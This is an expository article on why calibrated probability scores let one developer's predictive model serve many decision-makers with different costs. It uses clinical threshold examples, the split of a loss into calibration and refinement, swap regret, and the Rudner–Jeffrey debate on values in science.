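# Calibration and the handover of predictive models from developers to decision-makers

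## Why builders and users of a predictor need calibrated probabilities

A predictive model uses facts about a case to estimate the probability of an event, such as a heart attack within ten years or rain tomorrow. This estimate is called a score. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often the event happens, so that one in five patients with a score of 20% has a heart attack within ten years. Calibration matters most when one institution builds the model and another acts on it.

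Usually, a university group or a software company (the developer) trains a model to predict, say, the risk of cancer, and many clinics (the users, or decision-makers) use it to help choose whom to treat. The developer trains the model by minimising a loss, a formula that measures how far the scores lie from the outcomes. The two standard losses are squared error and log loss. For a score v, squared error is (1 − v)² if the event occurs and v² if it does not. Log loss is −ln v if the event occurs and −ln(1 − v) if it does not. Neither formula includes the price of a biopsy or the consequences of a late diagnosis. Each clinic has to weigh these itself, and they differ from one clinic to the next.

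Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024), in *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning*, call this gap between machine learning experts and the people who use their models an "institutional separation" and argue that calibration bridges it. In their example, a medical facility takes a risk model trained on a general loss and decides on treatment using its own costs. Vendors face the same gap. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) points out that a platform or forecasting vendor often has to choose which predictor to ship without knowing every user's payoffs, and that the predictor may have to serve many different decisions at once. The model is often proprietary, so users cannot refit it to their own costs.

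A developer with a single customer can instead build the customer's costs into the training loss, if it knows those costs and expects them to stay the same. This technique is called cost-sensitive learning. Verma and colleagues accept that calibration may be unnecessary when an institution cares about only one cost function. The case for calibration depends on the model having many users, or one user whose costs the developer does not know.

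### The treatment threshold

Take the simplest decision, with two options: treat or do not treat. The patient either has the event or does not. (The event may be a disease already present, or one that will come without treatment.) That makes four possible results, and the clinic puts a cost on each: c_TP for a treated patient who needed it, c_FP for a treated patient who did not, c_FN for an untreated patient who needed treatment, and c_TN for an untreated patient who did not. If the probability of the event is p, then on average

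- treating costs p·c_TP + (1 − p)·c_FP
- not treating costs p·c_FN + (1 − p)·c_TN

Treating is cheaper when p·(c_FN − c_TP) exceeds (1 − p)·(c_FP − c_TN). The difference c_FN − c_TP is the benefit of a needed treatment, and c_FP − c_TN is the harm of a needless one. So the clinic should treat when p × benefit > (1 − p) × harm, which is the same as

p > harm / (harm + benefit)

The clinic's decision threshold is harm / (harm + benefit). Because the threshold depends only on the clinic's harms and benefits, and p comes only from the model, one institution can build the model and another can decide how to act on its predictions.

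The physicians Pauker and Kassirer brought the rule into medicine in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the same quantity as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is benefit and H is harm. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added the option of ordering a test first, which produces two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one.

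The formula can also be used in reverse, to infer a person's values from their threshold. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use the example of prostate biopsy. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer has a threshold of 10%. The odds at 10% are 1 to 9, so the doctor considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* applies the same arithmetic to a man who would accept a biopsy only if his risk were at least 20%, and finds that he considers a missed cancer four times as bad. Both positions are reasonable. The 2019 guide describes a younger patient with school-age children who wants any lethal cancer found early, and a patient who dislikes invasive procedures. Vickers and colleagues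 would consider it unreasonable to require a risk above 20% for a prostate biopsy. A threshold of 2 or 3% would be a stretch for that procedure but is plausible for a skin biopsy, which is much safer.

The treatment's effectiveness affects the threshold by changing the benefit. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and gives 1% of those who take it a side effect as bad as a heart attack. For a patient who would otherwise have had a heart attack, the drug removes 10% of the harm of an attack and adds 1%, a net benefit of 9%. For any other patient, it causes a harm of 1%. The threshold is therefore 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, with the same side effects, the threshold would be 5%.

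Djulbegovic and colleagues warn that the classic formula goes wrong when doctors define the disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent. With recurrent blood clots, for instance, the recurrence is the diagnosis, and an analyst who includes its damage in both the probability and the utilities counts it twice. They instead assume that the patient has the underlying disease and set the threshold for the risk of the outcome at the harm of treatment divided by the relative risk reduction. For the imaginary heart drug, that is 1% divided by 10%, which is again 10%. The two calculations agree because the benefit in the first was net of side effects and applied only to patients who would have had the attack.

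### What a yes/no answer or a bare score leaves out

A developer who hands over only a flag, "high risk" or "low risk", has already chosen the threshold, and with it a ratio of harm to benefit. A 50% threshold gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight. A clinic that considers a missed cancer nine times worse than a false alarm cannot undo this, because patients at 5% and 40% risk get the same label. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, an analyst comparing a yes/no test with a risk model has to read the test's results as probabilities of 1 and 0. Every threshold in between then leads to the same decisions, so a doctor who worries more about missing cancer and one who worries more about unnecessary biopsies treat the same patients.

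A score whose values don't correspond to known probabilities, such as points from 0 to 100, has a different defect. A clinic can use it to rank patients by risk but not to decide where to set its threshold. A clinic with plenty of outcome records could work out what 62 points means among its own patients, but it would then be doing the developer's calibration. Vickers and colleagues say that nobody can use a model to make a decision if they don't know whether a predicted risk of 40% is high or low.

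Richardson and Pospisil, in *Why model calibration matters and how to achieve it*, describe the same limit in their work at Google. An uncalibrated model can rank advertisements by their chance of a click, but working out the expected number of clicks, and so whether an advertisement earns more than it costs, requires calibrated probabilities. Other programs can also use a model's scores. In their example, a spam filter takes as an input another model's estimate of whether an email is important. If the importance scores drift upwards, an engineer can raise the cut-off for "important", and that part of the system seems to work again. But the spam filter still receives the inflated scores and begins to let spam through, even though the order of the emails never changed.

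Weather forecasting had this division of labour long before machine learning. A forecaster issues a chance of frost, and growers, builders and road crews decide what to do about it. In the cost-loss model, which meteorologists were already analysing in the 1960s, a user can pay C for protection whatever the weather, or go without and lose L if bad weather comes. If the chance of bad weather is p, going without costs pL on average, so protection is worth buying when p is above C/L. The treatment threshold gives the same result, because needless protection wastes C, needed protection saves L − C, and C / (C + L − C) is C/L. A grower with a cheap frost cover and a valuable crop may act at 5% while a builder waits for 60%, and the forecaster can issue the same number to both. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) applies this set-up to modern forecasts. Each cost function encodes one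 decision-maker's preferences and weights different parts of the range of outcomes, so a forecast's general skill does not necessarily indicate how good a particular user's decisions will be.

### What calibration means

The threshold rule assumes that p is the real probability. The clinic has only the score. Write X for the facts about a patient, f(X) for the score, and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if the event occurs and Y = 0 if it does not. The predictor f is calibrated if

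E[Y | f(X) = v] = v

for every score v that occurs. In words: take all the patients with score v, and the share of them who have the event is v. Meteorologists call the same property reliability.

The definition applies to groups of patients who share a score. If a predictor is calibrated, the patients it scores at 20% have an average risk of 20%, though some may have a personal risk of 8% and others 44%.

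In a hypothetical example, a developer's model scores 1,000 patients, giving 500 of them a score of 5%, 300 a score of 20% and 200 a score of 60%. In these groups, 25, 60 and 120 patients later have the event, which is exactly 5%, 20% and 60%, so the model is calibrated. Three clinics use the model, and each sees patients just like these. Clinic A offers a mild treatment to patients who score at least 10%, Clinic B treats those who score at least 30%, and Clinic C performs a risky operation only on those who score at least 65%.

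| Clinic | Threshold | Harm : benefit | Whom it treats | Treated, with event | Treated, without event | Untreated, with event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1 : 9 | the 20% and 60% groups (500 patients) | 180 | 320 | 25 |
| B | 30% | 3 : 7 | the 60% group (200 patients) | 120 | 80 | 85 |
| C | 65% | 13 : 7 | nobody | 0 | 0 | 205 |

Clinic C leaves all 205 patients with the event untreated, which is the right choice given how it weighs benefits and harms. Operating on the 60% group would bring 120 benefits of 7 each, or 840, against 80 harms of 13 each, or 1,040. The developer didn't need to know these weights. It supplied three probabilities, and each clinic chose its own threshold for operating.

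### Accuracy, discrimination and refinement

People often run calibration together with other virtues of a predictor, and a model can have any of them without being calibrated.

Accuracy is the share of cases that a yes/no prediction gets right. With a 50% cutoff on the scores of the 1,000 patients, the prediction is right for the 120 patients with the event in the top group and the 715 without it in the other two groups, or 835 in all. Predicting "no event" for everybody would be right for 795, which is not much worse. This comparison is a poor measure of the model's value to the clinics, because a 50% cutoff treats both kinds of error as equally bad and none of the three clinics considers them so.

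Discrimination is how well the scores rank patients with the event above patients without it. The common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. The three-group model has an AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, rescaling them doesn't change it. Vickers and colleagues give the example of dividing every predicted risk by ten, which leaves the AUC unchanged, but a man whose risk is 40% is now told it is 4% and turns down the biopsy. For the 1,000 patients, the same change would reduce the scores to 0.5%, 2% and 6%, and even clinic A would treat nobody.

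Real models pose the same problem in a milder form. *Decision curve analysis* describes a comparison of two models for prostate cancer in men with a raised blood marker. The Sunnybrook model had a higher AUC than the PCPT model (0.67 versus 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. A clinic cannot tell from those facts alone which model to use.

*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) shows the difference between discrimination and calibration on a single graph. One curve shows the distribution of scores for patients with the event, and another shows it for patients without the event. The less the curves overlap, the better the scores discriminate (Simeone uses the term "accuracy" for a similar property). Calibration depends on the relative heights of the curves at each score. If both outcomes are equally common, the scores are calibrated when, at each score v, the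 curve for patients with the event makes up a share v of the combined height. Simeone draws all four combinations, including well-separated scores that are miscalibrated and calibrated scores that do not separate the patients at all.

Refinement is how far a predictor separates cases into groups with different true rates, regardless of the probability it assigns to each group. Swapping the predicted probabilities of the 20% and 60% groups would lower the AUC but not change the refinement, because the groups would still contain the same cases.

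Two variants of the example show how refinement affects which patients a clinic treats. The original model and both variants are calibrated and differ only in refinement. In the first variant, the developer merges the 5% and 20% groups. The merged group has 85 events among 800 patients, so its calibrated score is 10.6%, just above clinic A's threshold, and A now treats all 1,000 patients. In the second, the developer adds a blood test that splits the 300 patients at 20% into 200 at 8%, with 16 events, and 100 at 44%, with 44 events. Clinic A can now leave out the 200, and clinic B also treats the 100.

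*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) ranks forecasts by refinement, using a formal definition from the statisticians DeGroot and Fienberg. A calibrated forecast is at least as refined as another if someone who sees only the first can imitate the second by replacing each score with one drawn at random, with odds that depend on the original score. The three-group forecast is at least as refined as the merged one, because anyone who has it can merge the groups. For many pairs, neither forecast can imitate the other, and which one scores better can then depend on the loss. The most refined forecast is p*(x) = E[Y | X = x], the true rate given everything in the data about a patient. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) notes that this best possible predictor is calibrated, but that a calibrated predictor need not be the best possible.

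### How a loss splits into calibration and refinement

Calibration and refinement both show up in the loss that the developer minimises, and the algebra is short. Take all the patients with score v, and let c be the share of them who have the event. Their average squared error is

c(1 − v)² + (1 − c)v² = (v − c)² + c(1 − c)

The term (v − c)² is the calibration error of this group, and it vanishes when v = c. The term c(1 − c) is the refinement error. It is small when nearly everyone or nearly no one in the group has the event, largest when half do, and it does not contain v at all. Averaging over all the groups gives the loss of the whole model:

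loss = calibration error + refinement error

A better-refined predictor has a lower refinement error, which is a slightly unfortunate piece of naming.

The split works for every proper loss, meaning one whose expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. For log loss, which is proper, the calibration error of a group is the Kullback–Leibler divergence c ln(c/v) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − v)), and the refinement error is the entropy −c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c). Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) write in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that Sanders introduced the split for squared error in 1963. Bröcker credits DeGroot and Fienberg with a similar result for any proper loss with two outcomes, and extends it to any finite number of outcomes.

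The table below shows squared error for the 1,000 patients. The last row is for a predictor that gives every patient the overall rate, 205 in 1,000.

| Predictor | AUC | Calibration error | Refinement error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three groups (5%, 20%, 60%) | 0.81 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| With the extra blood test | 0.83 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Three groups, scores divided by ten | 0.81 | 0.069 | 0.120 | 0.189 |
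| 20.5% for everyone | 0.50 | 0 | 0.163 | 0.163 |

When its scores are divided by ten, the model has a higher loss than a predictor that gives every patient the same probability. Bröcker notes that, in general, a loss alone cannot determine in advance which of two forecasts will do better, because one forecast's lack of calibration may outweigh the other's lack of refinement.

The split also shows which faults are easy to fix. Berta and colleagues prove that the calibration error is exactly the part of the loss that the best possible relabelling of the scores would remove, and the refinement error is what remains. Multiplying the shrunken scores by ten removes the calibration error of 0.069, but no relabelling will separate the 300 patients in the middle group. Separating them requires more information about them or a model that makes better use of the existing information, and normally only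 the developer can supply either.

In theory, training on a proper loss minimizes both calibration error and refinement error. As Verma and colleagues set out, the predictor with the lowest possible loss is the true rate given X, which has no calibration error. Actual training stops well short of that predictor. When Berta and colleagues trained a neural network to classify images, the two errors reached their lowest points at different times. Training usually stops when the total loss on held-out data is lowest, but in their experiment neither error was at its lowest then. They also prove, for a simplified form of logistic regression, that minimizing each error requires different model settings. They recommend training for refinement alone and calibrating afterwards.

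Common engineering choices also cause miscalibration. Richardson and Pospisil list random forests, naive Bayes and modern neural networks among the methods that are often miscalibrated without further adjustment. They also describe a Google model that predicts whether a user will opt out of notifications. Opt-outs are rare, and developers often give rare cases extra weight in training, which shifts all the probabilities. So even if a developer says a model was trained on log loss, a clinic has little evidence that events given a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time.

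### The constant predictor

The predictor that gives every patient 20.5% is the standard warning against asking for calibration alone. It puts all 1,000 patients in one group, and 205 of them have the event, so it meets the definition exactly. Weather forecasters call this approach climatology. A forecast that gives the long-run frequency of rain every day will always be reliable. Richardson and Pospisil's version is a filter that gives every email a 10% chance of being spam when 10% of email is spam. The filter is perfectly calibrated but useless for separating spam from other email.

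Because all 1,000 patients have the same score, each clinic treats either everyone or no one. The score is above clinic A's threshold of 10%, so A treats all the patients. It is below the thresholds of clinics B (30%) and C (65%), so they treat nobody.

Losing the three-group model affects the clinics unequally. We can measure each clinic's gain in its own units, weighting benefits and harms by its ratio. Clinic A gains 180 × 9 − 320 × 1 = 1,300 with the three-group model and 205 × 9 − 795 × 1 = 1,050 by treating everyone, so it keeps most of the value. Clinic B's gain falls from 120 × 7 − 80 × 3 = 600 to zero. Clinic C loses nothing because it was already treating nobody. A developer therefore needs to know who will use the model to judge how much refinement is worth.

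Even here, no clinic did worse by taking the number at face value. If clinic A had distrusted the 20.5% and treated nobody, it would have given up its 1,050. If clinic B had treated everyone, its total would have been 205 × 7 − 795 × 3 = −950. Simeone states that acting on a calibrated score as if it were true is optimal on average, but only among the ways of acting that use nothing but the score. With a constant score, those ways are few and poor. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves in a few lines that trusting a calibrated score is always the best of them, for any user with any payoffs.

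## The argument that calibration serves every cost function

The proof needs only the definition of calibration and some arithmetic, and it works for any number of options. Suppose a user can choose from a list of actions, and write cost(a, y) for what action a costs when the outcome is y. A user who takes a score of v as the true probability expects action a to cost, on average,

v × cost(a, 1) + (1 − v) × cost(a, 0)

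The user's best response to v is the action with the lowest expected cost. When there are two actions, the best response is the threshold rule.

If a predictor is calibrated, then for every list of actions and every cost function, best response costs no more on average than any other rule that chooses an action from the score alone.

Verma and colleagues take their version of the argument from a 2024 blog post by the computer scientists Georgy Noarov and Aaron Roth, but the idea dates from the 1990s or earlier.

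### The proof and its converse

Imagine a fourth clinic, D, which sees the same 1,000 patients as clinics A, B and C. It can do nothing, prescribe tablets or operate. Doing nothing costs 100 for a patient with the event and 0 for anyone else. Tablets cost 54 with the event and 4 without, and an operation costs 35 with the event and 25 without. Taking the scores at face value, the clinic works out these expected costs per patient:

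| Score | Patients | Nothing | Tablets | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 5 | 6.5 | 25.5 |
| 20% | 300 | 20 | 14 | 27 |
| 60% | 200 | 60 | 34 | 31 |

Its best response is to leave the 5% group untreated, give tablets to the 20% group and operate on the 60% group. A four-step proof shows that no other use of the scores has a lower cost.

1. Take all the patients with score v. Because the predictor is calibrated, a share v of them have the event.
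2. If they all get action a, their average cost is v × cost(a, 1) + (1 − v) × cost(a, 0). The clinic calculated exactly this figure on paper, so the cheapest action on paper is also the cheapest in fact.
3. Any other rule that sees only the score must give the whole group one action, or divide the group at random among several. Either way its average cost for the group is at least the lowest figure.
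4. Best response is therefore at least as cheap as the other rule in every group. Add up the groups, weighted by size, and it is at least as cheap overall.

In the 20% group, for example, 60 patients have the event and 240 do not. Giving tablets to all 300 patients costs 60 × 54 + 240 × 4 = 4,200, or 14 per patient, as in the table.

Conversely, an uncalibrated predictor leads some user to the wrong decision. Suppose patients with a score of 20% have the event 40% of the time. A clinic with a threshold of 30% leaves them untreated when it should treat them. Whenever the score and the true rate differ, some threshold lies between them, and a user with that threshold takes the wrong action for the whole group. If we scale that user's harm and benefit to add up to 1, the loss per patient is the distance between the threshold and the true rate. That is 0.10 for the clinic at 30% and almost 0.20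 for one whose threshold is just above the score. A clinic with a threshold of 45% loses nothing, because 20% and 40% are both below it.

### Swap regret

Computer scientists usually state the theorem in terms of regret, which is how much better a user could have done in hindsight. Blum and Mansour (2007), in *From External to Internal Regret*, distinguish two kinds. External regret compares a user's results with those of the best single action, taken every time. Internal regret compares them with the results of consistently replacing one action with another, such as operating wherever clinic D prescribed tablets. Swap regret allows any number of these replacements at once. In symbols, it is the largest value, over all functions σ from actions to actions, of

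E[cost(a, Y) − cost(σ(a), Y)]

where a is the action the user took.

Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) state in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that a predictor is calibrated if and only if no user who best responds to it has any swap regret. In their example, the forecast chance of rain is 20% on half the days and 80% on the other half, and it rains at those rates. Someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% makes the right choice on 80% of days, and no swap of actions would raise that figure.

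One direction of the equivalence follows from the theorem, since best response followed by a swap is a rule that uses only the score. The other direction needs users with more than two actions. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) describes a predictor that gives half the cases 25% and the other half 75%, when the event never happens in the first group and always happens in the second. A clinic with a threshold of 10% treats everybody. It would gain by not treating the 25% group, but because both groups get the same action, a swap would stop treatment for both. No user with only two actions has any swap regret here. A user who chooses a number a between 0 and 1, with loss (a − y)², does have swap regret. This user's best response is the score itself, so each score leads to a different action, and swapping 25% for 0 and 75% for 1 cuts the average loss from 1/16 to 0.

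The link between calibration and swaps comes from game theory. In a correlated equilibrium, an umpire draws a pair of moves from a distribution that both players know and privately tells each player which to make. Neither player can gain by any rule for replacing recommended moves with others if the other player obeys. This is the same as having no swap regret, though Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, do not use that term. They proved that if two players meet repeatedly, make calibrated forecasts of each other's moves and best respond to them, the frequencies of their moves approach the set of correlated equilibria.

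Their central step concerns the rounds in which a player chose move x. In each of them, x was the best response to that round's forecast. Because expected payoff is linear in the probabilities, x is also the best response to the average of those forecasts. Calibration makes this average equal to the frequencies of the opponent's actual moves in those rounds. So x was the best single reply to those moves, and the player would not have done better by replacing it with another move in all of those rounds.

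The result can fail when a forecast makes two actions equally good. Foster and Vohra describe two people matching pennies, where one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. Both forecast a 50% chance of heads, so they are indifferent and break the tie by showing heads on even rounds and tails on odd ones. Both forecasts are calibrated, yet the coins match every time and the same player always loses. Foster and Vohra require a fixed rule for ties, so the theorem does not cover the losing player, whose choice depends on the round number as well as the forecast.

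### One user with known costs

A single user needs less than full calibration. Foster and Vohra's central step uses only averages over all the rounds with the same action. If the scores that lead clinic B to treat are right on average, and so are the scores that lead it not to treat, clinic B has no swap regret, even if every individual score is wrong. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024) describes this condition as weaker than full calibration but dependent on the user's utility function. A developer can aim for it only if they know that function.

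Even that condition is not strictly needed. Hu and Wu give the example of a forecaster who says 40% when it rains on 20% of days and 60% when it rains on 80%. Every forecast is wrong by 20 percentage points. Someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is above 50% loses nothing, because correcting the forecasts would not move any of them across that threshold. A developer who knows that all its customers have a threshold of 50% can ship this predictor, or just tell them each day whether to take an umbrella.

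These customers would still underestimate how often they made the right choice, expecting to do so on 60% of days when they would do so on 80%.

### Knowing the cost in advance

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) sets out two things that a decision-maker wants from a bought-in predictor. One is no regret from acting on its predictions. The other, which matters to anyone with a budget, is accurate loss estimation: the average loss that the user calculates from the predictions should equal the average loss that follows.

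Clinic D can do this calculation before treating anyone. Its expected cost is 500 × 5 + 300 × 14 + 200 × 31 = 12,900, or 12.9 per patient, and its actual cost is the same. If the developer had divided all the scores by ten, D would do nothing for any patient and expect a cost of 2.05 per patient, but the actual cost would be 20.5.

Step 2 of the proof applies to any action, so a user of a calibrated predictor can also work out the cost of rules that are not best responses. A manager can compare the present policy with a cheaper one without testing either. This is useful because outcomes often arrive late or not at all, and Zhao and colleagues note that a hospital may be unable to follow up all its patients. Accurate estimates also rule out regret, because if the clinic has the right cost for every rule, the rule with the lowest estimated cost also has the lowest actual cost. Zhao and colleagues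 prove that full calibration is equivalent to accurate estimates for all loss functions and all decision rules.

*Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson, 2025) treats forecasts that come true and costs that the user can foresee as two separate purposes of calibration. For yes/no outcomes, the two coincide under suitable definitions. With more outcomes they can differ, which is one reason for weaker guarantees such as decision calibration. The paper's example is a system in Wisconsin schools that predicts whether pupils will graduate on time and sorts them into high, medium and low risk. The scores are not calibrated, even on average within each category. The high-risk pupils do graduate least often, so a school can use the label to identify the pupils who are worst off, but it cannot rely on the scores to estimate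 how many of them will drop out.

### The premises

The theorem has five premises.

1. The probabilities are exact, and not just roughly right.
2. The population is the same. The user's cases come from the population on which the predictor is calibrated.
3. The action does not alter the predicted outcome. The score has to mean the same thing whether or not the user acts.
4. The user has only the score. The user knows nothing else about the case that bears on the outcome, and the costs depend only on the action and the outcome.
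5. The user minimises expected cost.

Later sections discuss the first four. The fifth excludes fewer people than it seems to, because costs need not be measured in money. If one hard frost would ruin a grower, the grower can set the cost of that frost at ten times the money lost. This changes the grower's threshold, and the theorem applies to the new costs.

The argument does exclude a user who cares about how costs are spread over the cases as well as about their average. Suppose clinic D decides that no more than 5% of its patients may suffer a cost above 50. Its best response, which minimises expected cost, breaks this limit. Under it, 25 untreated patients have the event and suffer a cost of 100, and 60 patients on tablets have it and suffer 54, so 85 patients, or 8.5%, are above 50. D can meet the limit by operating on the 20% group as well, which leaves only the 25 untreated patients,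 or 2.5%, above 50 but raises the total cost by 3,900 to 16,800.

The scores are still useful to it, because it can calculate both percentages beforehand. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* proves that a predictor is calibrated exactly when the real pairs of score and outcome have the same distribution as pairs whose outcomes are drawn at random with the stated probabilities. A user can therefore correctly calculate in advance anything that depends only on scores, actions and outcomes, including the share of patients above some limit. A risk-averse user can treat calibrated scores as true probabilities, but may have to plan for the whole group of patients at once instead of deciding case by case.

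*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) argues that a different output, the prediction set, suits users who want a high-probability guarantee. A prediction set is a list of outcomes that includes the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 95%. The user finds the worst result each action could have if the true outcome is in the set, then picks the action whose worst result is least bad. According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), this is the best strategy for someone who sees only the set and wants to protect their expected result against every data distribution compatible with the chosen frequency.

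With the 1,000 patients and a target of 95%, the sets would be "no event" for the 5% group and "either" for everyone else. Clinic D would do nothing for the first 500 patients and operate on the others, as it had already planned from the scores. But the choice of 95% depends on how much risk is acceptable, and a developer who ships only the sets makes that choice for the clinics. Each clinic can build its own sets if the developer instead ships calibrated probabilities for a yes/no outcome.

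### Averages and individuals

Even when all five premises hold, the guarantee is about averages over a population, and Zhao and colleagues warn against reading it as a promise about individual decisions. Take 200 patients whom the original model scores at 20%, of whom 40 have the event. One developer adds a blood test that divides them into halves with rates of 5% and 35%. Another adds a scan, which also divides them into halves with rates of 5% and 35%, but not the same halves. The events might fall like this:

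| | Scan model: 5% | Scan model: 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Blood-test model: 5% | 0 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Blood-test model: 35% | 5 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

All three models are calibrated. A patient in the top right cell has a risk of 20% according to the original model, 5% according to the blood-test model and 35% according to the scan model. Clinic B, with its threshold of 30%, treats this patient only if it bought the scan model. Each number is the true event rate in a different group to which the patient belongs. Verma and colleagues relate this to what philosophers call the reference class problem, the difficulty of deciding which of a person's many groups to use for their probability. A clinic with both new models would see that 10% of patients with this pair of scores have the event, a figure that neither model gives and that is not the average of the two.

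Calibration cannot settle which model to use, because many different models can be calibrated on the same data, as Jessica (2024) points out in *calibration for everyone and every decision maybe*. In *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, Du, Ngo and Wu (2025) construct two predictors that are both approximately calibrated for one user's decision but recommend opposite actions for almost half of the population.

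Calibration also doesn't show that the forecaster understands anything. Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who sees past outcomes and adds some randomness to the forecasts can approach calibration on any sequence of events, even if an opponent picks the events to make the forecasts fail.

Du and colleagues show that adjusting two models until they agree can make a user's decisions worse, even though the models' errors fall. They examine an existing procedure called Reconcile, which finds the cases where two models disagree and corrects the models' average error there. Their example, with round numbers in place of their algebra, is a hospital where half of the patients are never ill (type 1) and half always are (type 2). The hospital treats anyone whose predicted risk is above 50%.

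| | Type 1 (never ill) | Type 2 (always ill) | Squared error | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before the update | 40% | 20% | 0.40 | half |
| Model after the update | 60% | 40% | 0.36 | all |

Before the update, the hospital treats nobody and is wrong about the ill patients. Afterwards it treats all the healthy patients and none of the ill ones, even though the model's squared error has fallen and it now agrees perfectly with its rival. This does not contradict the theorem, because neither version is calibrated. But a hospital cannot tell from a vendor's announcement of a more accurate version whether its own decisions will improve.

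### When one calibrated predictor is better for everyone

Calibration removes this danger, but a calibrated model with a lower error can still be worse for some users. Suppose a rival developer offers a calibrated model that gives 100 of the 1,000 patients a score of 80% and the other 900 a score of 13.9%. The table compares it with the three-group model and with the version of that model that adds the blood test from the previous section, which splits the 20% group into patients at 8% and at 44%. The gains are in each clinic's own units, as before.

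| Model | Squared error | Gain, clinic A (10%) | Gain, clinic B (30%) | Gain, clinic C (65%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three groups | 0.120 | 1,300 | 600 | 0 |
| Three groups with the extra blood test | 0.111 | 1,340 | 740 | 0 |
| Rival | 0.124 | 1,050 | 500 | 300 |

The rival model has the highest squared error, but it is the only one useful to clinic C. The blood-test version is at least as good as the plain three-group model for all three clinics, and would be for any other clinic.

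This is because the blood-test model is more refined, in DeGroot and Fienberg's sense, than the three-group model. Its user can replace both 8% and 44% with 20% and then do whatever a user of the three-group model would do. This rule uses only the score, so by the theorem best response costs no more than following it. The argument doesn't depend on any particular costs, so it applies to every user.

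The statistician David Blackwell had proved the converse around 1950 for experiments in general. If every user does at least as well with one source of information as with another, someone with the better source can imitate the worse. For calibrated forecasts of a yes/no event, a developer can check whether one forecast is at least as good for every user by considering only users with two actions. For each threshold t, the developer calculates how much each patient's score exceeds t, counting scores below t as zero, and averages the results. One forecast is at least as good for everyone if its average is at least as high at every t. At a threshold of 10%, the average is 0.130 for the three-group model and 0.105 for the rival, but at 65% it is 0 for the three-group model and 0.015 for the rival. Neither model is better for everyone, so a developer who can ship only one has to decide which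 clinics matter more.

### Rudner, Jeffrey and the division of labour

Philosophers of science were arguing about this division of labour in the 1950s. Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), started from the fact that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their work. A developer who ships a "high risk" flag makes the same kind of judgement.

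Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let others apply their own values. One of his examples was the hypothesis that a vaccine is free of live polio virus. The confidence we need depends on whether children or animals will receive the vaccine, and a scientist cannot foresee every use, so no single standard for acceptance would be right. The theorem supports Jeffrey's proposal by showing that, if the five premises hold, a probability is all that any user needs from the scientist.

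Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 20% is to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, which again raises the question of how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is not the same as accepting a hypothesis about it. That answer may be good for a scientist reporting a personal opinion, but it is weaker for a developer, because calling a model calibrated is a factual claim about how often events happen. A developer who tells clinics that a model is calibrated has tested it on a limited number of patients and decided that the test was good enough. How much that decision matters depends on how much a small error harms the user.

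Later critics examined the judgments made before a model produces a probability. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas discusses studies of rats exposed to dioxin, in which pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of liver tissue. When a slide is borderline, a pathologist has to lean towards either false alarms or misses. A predictive model inherits these choices through its training data. If the pathologists who labelled the biopsies tended to call borderline tissue cancer, a model can match their labels perfectly and still give every clinic probabilities that reflect the pathologists' preference for false alarms over misses.

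Katie Steele's objection, in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012), concerns how scientists report their beliefs. They often have to use a standard format, such as the confidence scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Their beliefs rarely fit the format exactly, so when scientists choose how to report them, they also choose which misunderstanding to risk. Developers make the same kind of choice when they round scores or turn them into colours.

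Gregor Betz defended Jeffrey's side in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). He argued that scientists can hedge their claims, by reporting a range or saying that they do not know, until what remains is as certain as the everyday facts we all rely on. This largely answers Rudner, since nobody needs to weigh the consequences of error for a claim that is beyond reasonable doubt. But a hedged report may not be enough to act on. A clinic with a threshold of 20% learns little from "between 15% and 25%", and the theorem covers only users who receive a single number.

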